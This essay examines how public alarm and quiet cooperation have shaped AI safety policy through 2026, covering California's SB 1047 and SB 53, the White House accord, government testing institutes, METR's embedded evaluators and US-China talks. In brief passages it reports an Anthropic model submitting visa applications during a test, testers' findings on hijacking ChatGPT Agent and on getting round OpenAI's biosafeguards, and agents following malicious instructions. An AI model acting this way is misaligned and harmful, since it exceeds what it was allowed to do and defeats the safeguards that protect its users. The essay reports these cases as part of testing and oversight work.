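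The French government had chosen the name "Action Summit" months before Donald Trump's election, so his victory probably doesn't explain the change. A host decides what its summit is about, and France wanted investment while India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits. More governments, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration in New Delhi than the one at Bletchley, perhaps because it committed them to less on safety.

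Some of what began at Bletchley has continued. Governments there commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio leads, and its second edition came out shortly before the New Delhi summit. Several countries also set up institutes to test AI models. As with the pandemic programmes, the staffed institutions continued after the political enthusiasm that had created them faded.

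Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The plan Trump published that July was a roadmap for keeping American "global leadership" in AI, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. A president can issue an executive order quickly, while the public is still alarmed, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

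### Two bills in California

California comes closest to a controlled comparison between an alarming argument for regulation and a calm one. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

Supporters of SB 1047, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who campaigned for it, openly warned of catastrophe. The bill defined "critical harms" as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for instance from an AI-designed weapon or an attack on infrastructure. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, but the legislature passed it comfortably.

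When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he appointed a group of experts to advise him on what to do instead. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener based SB 53 largely on that advice.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
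|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose model took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Those whose model took over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for firms earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish it and follow it |
| Full shutdown | Company must be able to do it | No requirement |
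| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 and SB 53 both included protections for whistleblowers. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation of SB 1047 would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

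The comparison suggests that framing matters. Both bills had the same author, state and governor, but the one that became law came with a sober expert report and an emphasis on transparency. A campaigner could reasonably conclude that legislators find it easier to support disclosure than protection against an existential threat.

But the table shows that much else had changed too. SB 53 left out SB 1047's audit, shutdown requirement and general duty of care, so companies had less reason to fight it. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support after Wiener amended it, endorsed SB 53. By then, several large developers had signed a European code that asked for similar safety plans, and most had promised such plans in Seoul. SB 53 therefore mostly required them to do things they had already agreed to do.

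Newsom's own reasons don't fit the framing explanation well either. He objected to SB 1047 because it singled out the largest models, regardless of their use, and might give the public a false sense of security. In the same message he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Wiener also kept catastrophe in the second bill, SB 53, which defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

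The alarm over SB 1047 may even have helped SB 53. It led Newsom to commission the report, and the tougher bill made the later one look moderate, much as a radical group can make more moderate groups seem reasonable. But the two bills differed in content as well as framing, so one veto and one signature can't show which mattered. A proper test of framing would send legislators the same bill with two different covering letters.

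### Washington against the states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. The New York law's main requirements take effect in January 2027.

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to override them through the federal government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. In March 2026 the White House asked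 Congress to replace state rules with a national framework.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and through the end of September 2026 Congress had not passed the override Trump wanted. So SB 53 has survived longer under a hostile president than many people expected. California's attorney general can also sue companies that break it. But Patashnik thinks a reform becomes hard to undo when companies have built things around it that they would lose if it ended, and few have yet done that with SB 53. Many companies would prefer a single national rule, so they have a reason to help replace the law.

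### Signatures and private briefings

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement. Its signatories wanted governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

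The new statement improved on the 2023 statement by giving people a policy to support. It also drew supporters from far outside the groups that usually back such statements. But the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, did not adopt a prohibition, and the companies kept competing.

ControlAI, a campaign group that began in Britain, writes to individual members of parliament, briefs them in private on the risk of extinction, and asks them to sign a public call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. Like Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, the campaign delivers a frightening message in private, but it also asks legislators to take a public position.

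The supporters' names are public, so anyone can check the result. Even if all of them sat at Westminster, they would make up only about 7% of its roughly 1,480 members, and most had no government post. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but it still had not introduced a bill at the end of 2025. Many politicians will endorse such a call after a meeting, though some may have agreed with it beforehand. ControlAI can't yet show that their endorsements changed a law.

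### Before September 2026

The Trump administration had begun to reconsider AI safety months before the September alarm. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model proved strikingly good at finding ways to break into computer systems. Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, called the model a "wakeup call" and took the government's change of mind as an admission that large technology companies cannot regulate themselves. The institute is not a neutral judge, since it had argued this for years, but the timing is consistent with the model having prompted the change.

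On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to let national security agencies examine their most cyber-capable models before release. The order gave the government no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump delayed signing after objections from the industry and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and the final version allowed 30 days.

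The industry was preparing proposals too. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay suggesting a body to test advanced models. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the essay prompted talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which were under way before the September warnings. Also in July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI.

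Outside testing of AI systems was already a familiar proposal when the public became alarmed, so a government that wanted to act quickly could adopt it. This fits Kingdon's account of policy change, in which advocates often develop proposals before there is a chance to adopt them.

### Three weeks in September

When Coxon resigned on Tuesday 8 September, he said he was leaving the industry altogether. He argued that the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which he did not call fake, could not withstand the pressure on the companies. He said their researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes Hubinger, who replied the next day that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, or making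 sure that such a system does what people want.

That admission may have mattered more than the resignation. Companies can describe a departing employee as disgruntled, but Hubinger was still in charge of the work he was criticising.

On Thursday 10 September, Trump dismissed the fear of extinction. On Friday, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down. He promised to give outside evaluators access to the company's internal work and asked the government for an exemption from competition law so that the companies could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match him, and Musk also agreed. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on Sunday Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising things that would not happen, but also said, "We can put guardrails."

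Congress did not respond with legislation. On 14 September, Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) reported that members of both parties on the Senate Commerce Committee were discussing a bill, and that OpenAI was the most supportive of the companies. Some House Democrats wanted the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to postpone a recess until the House had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). But the president opposed regulation, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus on what to pass. Two weeks later, Johnson was offering "steady hands" but still no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

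Johnson's party controlled what reached the floor, so a Democratic demand for a vote was unlikely to succeed. The midterm elections were also less than two months away. Elections can give politicians a reason to respond to public fear, but they also leave less time to write and pass a bill.

### The accord of 29 September

Sixteen days after rejecting a slowdown, Trump hosted the heads of the technology industry for lunch at the White House. He and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI, signed a one-page document titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*,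 2026).

The companies agreed to four voluntary steps, mainly to check their own work. Each company is to adopt "robust internal controls" on its models and hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work. A committee of its board is then to review the internal and external auditors' reports. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) adds that the signatories left open the possibility of making these steps law "over time".

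Trump called the accord "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) noted that the accord sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it. American consumer protection law might provide weak enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a company that publicly promised an audit and never commissioned one. But the commission would have to choose to bring the case, and a promise of "robust" controls is so vague that few actions would clearly break it.

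The companies also did not promise to slow down, although three of their leaders had called for that less than three weeks earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology. Amodei, standing among the signatories, said how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

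The most specific criticism came from Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company that writes weak rules can pass an audit of whether it follows them and still be dangerous. In an Associated Press report republished by NPR, Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing and pointed to recent disclosures of hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between the companies.

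Others viewed the accord more favourably. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which uses another name for the accord, thought it was in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but left questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university as Jia, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. They have a point, because auditing AI models is a new field and a law passed in September might have entrenched poor methods.

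The accord also looks better beside California's failed bill, SB 1047, which would have required an outside audit every year from 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, but two years later all three voluntarily promised an audit. They have probably become more worried, and they probably also prefer a promise they can interpret to a duty a court can enforce.

The 2026 accord looks less impressive when compared with the promises of July 2023. Amazon and Microsoft made those promises but were not among the accord's six signatories. According to NPR, the companies were also already taking some of the accord's steps or had agreed to take them. But Nvidia and Musk's company signed the accord after taking no part in the 2023 promises, and the board committee gives a named group of directors a duty to read the auditor's findings.

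### What has happened since

The administration has followed up the accord with more than its wording required. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee government policy on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, is one of three vice-chairs.

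A real incident prompted the task force's first action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force's leaders then told AI companies that late reporting and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". One of the leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems.

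The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules.

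On 3 December the six companies accepted the first deadlines. By the end of the month each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises remain voluntary and that nobody has said when the auditors must finish.

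Dates make a vague promise easier to check. On 1 January a reporter can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But hiring an auditor is the easy part, and fewer people may be watching when the work is done. If attention halves every three months, as in the earlier illustration, about 85% of its 8 September level would have remained when the companies signed the accord, about 42% would remain at the end of December, and about 30% when the task force's time runs out.

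The voluntary review created in June has had less scrutiny. Companies and agencies have been using a framework that the government kept confidential. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret in October, when Democrats pressed the White House for answers (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). The public attention in September did not open the reviews to outsiders, who still can't tell how thorough they are.

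### The record against the four outcomes

Alarm about AI has drawn attention effectively, at least for short periods. The statements of 2023 put extinction on a summit's agenda, and Coxon's resignation led within days to questions for the president on a golf course. In February 2025, however, the American vice-president told a successor to that summit that safety was not his subject. Attention has since returned, but campaigners had little control over the timing.

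Support for a policy is harder to credit to alarm. Most Americans say they favour safety standards, but public support for caution was already high before the September warnings. By September 2026 the heads of three leading companies had asked for a slowdown, but they had helped cause the alarm as well as hearing it from others. In Parliament, ControlAI gathered more than 100 names by asking for them individually, and those meetings probably mattered more than news coverage.

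Governments and companies have adopted several measures after waves of alarm, though usually milder ones than campaigners wanted, such as a summit instead of a pause and, later, auditors instead of a slowdown. The two American state laws came from longer legislative work and contain less than SB 1047 did. Public fear still seems to have affected the timing of the 2026 accord. NPR describes the White House meeting, held five weeks before an election, as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Without that pressure, a president who had just rejected the warnings would have had little reason to sign anything. The accord's contents owed more to existing proposals and practices.

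There is almost no evidence yet on whether public alarm has lastingly reduced the danger from AI, which is the outcome that matters most. Publishing a safety plan or hiring an auditor makes a model safer only if the company then changes what it builds. OpenAI did change its behaviour during the alarm when it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, and Altman said that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all. But OpenAI made the decision itself and could reverse it, and outsiders cannot know whether it would have released the model if the public had been less alarmed.

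## What has quiet cooperation on AI safety achieved?

When OpenAI held back a model in September 2026, outsiders had no way to check its reasons. Some people are quietly trying to make such checks possible by testing models for governments or working as independent evaluators inside the companies. On other problems, scientists and officials from rival countries meet quietly to discuss shared dangers, and companies that discover something dangerous tell the government before telling the public.

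### Government testers

Britain opened the first national AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. It grew out of a taskforce ministers had announced that April, a month after the pause letter. The American government announced its own institute the week of the summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that sets technical standards.

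A company gives a government AI safety institute access to a model, ideally before release. Its staff try to get the model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, for example, and tell the company what they found. Governments can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons that companies don't have. But the British and American institutes can't demand a model or block a release, so both depend on the companies' goodwill. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not given the British institute early access. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their major new models before and after release, and by the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested a model from each company.

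The testing has led to repairs. In 2025 the American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also gave British testers versions of its models with some protections removed, and they sent back more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. These results are modest, and we know of them mainly because OpenAI chose to describe them, but few protests have led anyone to remove a specific danger so quickly.

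Both institutes have outlasted the governments that founded them, but under new names. Britain's Labour government kept the institute it inherited in 2024. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The centre kept testing American models and began assessing foreign ones. That September it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. The result may well be right, but the centre is not an ideal judge of Chinese models because it has a political reason to find fault with them.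 Patashnik would probably expect an agency to last if it finds a purpose that a new government values.

The institutes also belong to an international network, which ten members launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have run joint tests, including one of how well safeguards work in different languages. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member, so the network can't help the two main competitors check on each other.

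### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Companies know far more about their models than they publish or share with governments. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, had begun work on these terms.

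EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six-member METR team with equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, though its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

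In mid-November OpenAI announced its own scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within a scope they have agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could mean that a warning appears after a model's release, too late to affect the decision to release it.

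METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR was free to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

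Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would intensify the race that worries everyone involved. But the same reason also covers the information a company would most want to keep from competitors, and readers can't tell how much of the missing material fits each description. METR's right to disclose the redactions is therefore the most valuable of the terms, because it at least lets readers know that they are relying on METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

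*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The essay appeared a month before the detailed terms, but its main objections still apply. METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. A bank cannot do this to its supervisor, because the supervisor's powers come from law. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

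Gyges goes further and calls the arrangement so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That is hard to reconcile with METR's November report, in which METR stated near the top how much Anthropic had taken out. The comparison with banks is still misleading. A closer one is the panel of engineers who advised the Montreal Protocol, who also came from a small professional circle and depended on companies for information. But unlike METR, which can only publish, those engineers advised governments that could change the rules.

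### Scientists and officials from rival countries

Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists, much as Pugwash did for physicists. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The idea is that scientists can agree on what would be dangerous before their governments are ready to, and then take the agreement back to them. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help. Nobody at the meeting could commit a government to anything, and no government has turned the list into law.

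Officials have agreed on less, and it is easy to mistake what they have said for what they have written down.

| Date | Point of agreement | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Any way of checking |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | A White House fact sheet | Any power to decide |
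| September 2026 | A channel for communicating about AI incidents | The same fact sheet | A definition of "incident" |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Donald Trump's remarks to reporters | What the guardrails are |
| November 2026 | Humans should stay involved in military decisions | Remarks by Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary | Which decisions |

The 2024 statement required little change from either country, since neither is known to have planned to let a machine launch its missiles. It has no inspectors, who would in any case have trouble establishing how much a general relies on software. Its main value may be that a later leader who wanted to automate a launch would have to go back on a public position.

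*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreements that followed Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The incident channel could be the most useful of them. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might take it for an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. For that to work, both sides need to know when to call. For example, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, which might count as an incident or only as an embarrassment.

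The fact sheet is also one government's account. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports a cooler response from the Chinese foreign ministry, which said it respected the American choice of words. If the two governments' accounts differ even on the name, outsiders should be careful about drawing strong conclusions from the rest of the fact sheet.

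American officials set limits on the dialogue from the start. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Analysts interviewed for ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought some modest steps were possible, but substantial cooperation was unlikely soon because both countries see AI as central to their economic and military competition.

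On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. The agreement may still be real, as diplomats often settle the substance later, but with so little published, nobody outside the talks can yet say what either country has promised to do.

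Four days before Trump's remark, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a more surprising warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Some readers may see this as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and the article did not call for slowing down AI development. But it is some evidence that people close to China's leaders fear losing control of AI. American opponents of restraint often assume that the leaders don't share this fear.

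### Weaknesses in the internet's codes

The latest case of quiet cooperation concerns cryptography, the codes that keep internet traffic secure. In recent months OpenAI and Anthropic were each testing models they had not yet released, and researchers at both companies discovered that some of these codes have weaknesses. They reported the weaknesses to the American government. Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, after the government had disclosed that the discoveries existed.

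Computer security specialists call this approach coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, and publishes the details only after they have had time to do so. The maker of a program with an ordinary bug can send out a repair within weeks. The new weaknesses are in the mathematics, so the affected methods must be replaced in every browser, bank and power station that uses them. NIST has already adopted replacements, called post-quantum standards, to resist future quantum computers. They rest on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the discoveries do not affect them. But replacing the old methods everywhere normally takes years, and the details have to stay secret for much of that time.

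On 2 December the NSA, the American agency that protects the country's codes and breaks those of others, issued a joint statement with two other federal offices. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the government's call to switch to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and to switch their own systems by the first half of 2027 instead of taking several years, as they had previously planned.

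The calm wording did not reassure people. The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A mathematician called such a warning from the agency "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Nobody named the affected methods. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed, that it was "a big deal" and that he could not give all the details (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value. Other experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

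Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the secrecy caused the panic. On 3 December NIST (2026) issued a short statement that also named no methods, which left experts to guess. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which methods the NSA had told operators to remove and inferred a possible attack on a common family of elliptic curves, the mathematics behind much of today's web encryption. Partial secrecy has the same weakness that let Georgy Flyorov guess at the secret fission research in 1942, which is that competent rivals can interpret the clues even though most of the public cannot.

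Soghoian fears a rushed replacement, as costly as the repairs for the year 2000 but without the years of planning and testing. The worry is reasonable, but publishing everything at once seems unlikely to make organisations hurry less. Naming the affected methods while withholding the means of attack might have been a better compromise. Outsiders cannot judge whether that was possible without knowing the discoveries, because a skilled mathematician may be able to work out where to look from a name alone.

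The cooperation may also be turning into government control. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The sources said the agency was also considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to make such decisions.

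Experts quoted in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) doubt the plan would work, because clearances could shut foreign staff out of research they had started. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. The NSA reads other countries' messages, which gives it a reason to leave some flaws unrepaired, so its claim to be protecting the public should be trusted less readily than the same claim from NIST.

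### How much of this needed public alarm?

The government AI safety institutes followed the alarm of 2023. Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in his speech announcing the British institute. But outside testing of AI models began before the alarm. METR's predecessor examined GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, at least a week before the pause letter.

The evaluators' new access is the clearest product of the September 2026 alarm. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, but Amodei promised employee-like access only three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Anthropic tied the October announcement to that promise and to the White House accord. It did not say that public pressure had caused either, and Amodei may have had the idea already. But Anthropic could have offered this access at any time, and it did so during a week of widespread public concern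 about its safety.

Contact between rivals is harder to classify. The scientists' dialogues and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons came well before September 2026, and Bessent had discussed an incident channel with Chinese officials before Xi arrived. ABC News suggests that warnings by AI executives helped create the conditions for the summit, but no official in these accounts gave public fear as the reason. Superville and Tang reported that on 13 September Trump was playing down the need to check AI's development. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that nine days later he told the United Nations he would encourage the technology and not rein it in. By November he was talking about joint guardrails. He may have been influenced by alarm, by the wish for a successful meeting with Xi, or by both.

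The cryptography work owes least to the public. The NSA and its partners traced their effort to an executive order that Trump signed in June, three months before Coxon resigned, and said they had sped it up as AI improved. Their pace changed because someone privately reported a specific danger to people who could act on it. Fear probably played a part, but it was fear among a few informed officials, which Einstein and Szilard had also relied on.

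### Stay inside or leave?

People who are equally worried about AI disagree over where to direct their effort. Those who work inside companies and governments say that access matters most, because finding a flaw in a model requires access to it, and only staff can change how the company trains the next one. They can also be more accurate than campaigners, who have to rely on what companies publish. Officials also keep talking to people who do not embarrass them. The ChatGPT Agent repair depended on all three advantages. The testers had early access, their report was right, and OpenAI trusted them enough to act on it at once.

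Campaigners answer that a company can withdraw access whenever it likes, so the people who have it learn not to put it at risk. Insiders tend to understate the evidence for this. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand after the story came out, which also supports the case for publicity. In the cryptography case, Soghoian says that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they talk.

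Campaigners also say there is no time for quiet cooperation. Experts needed thirteen years to get from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol, and the AI institutes still have no legal powers after three. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk is close to right, building trust at that pace is not enough. But campaigns are slow too. The nuclear freeze movement drew a million people to New York and did not achieve a freeze.

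On 8 October 2026 Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice carried weight because he has done quiet work himself. He leads the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley and has spent years talking to officials and Chinese colleagues. The advice also fits Coxon's complaint that safety work could not withstand the pressure on the companies. On that view, careful researchers at these companies mainly make a reckless project look respectable.

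One argument for staying is that if every worried researcher left, people who worry less would build the same models. Something like this happened on a small scale in May 2024, when the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence resigned, one of them complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and went on releasing models. Hubinger's example also supports staying, because his admission that Anthropic had no plan carried more weight while he worked there.

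Neither example settles the matter. A company can easily absorb a few departures, but it might not be able to absorb hundreds at once, particularly if it could not hire people with the same skills. Hubinger is unusually frank, and for every employee like him there may be many who share the worry but say nothing. A researcher deciding whether to stay should probably ask whether she is likely to speak up. Someone who looks for dangerous flaws is also harder to replace with an indifferent colleague than someone who makes the models more capable and hopes to be a good influence.

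The choice is also less stark than the argument implies, because people can leave a company without joining a protest. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who became the American institute's first head of AI safety, both came from OpenAI. Outside checks need people who know how the companies work, and few of those people could have learned that outside them. People can also speak up while still employed, as the AI company employees who wrote to the government in July did.
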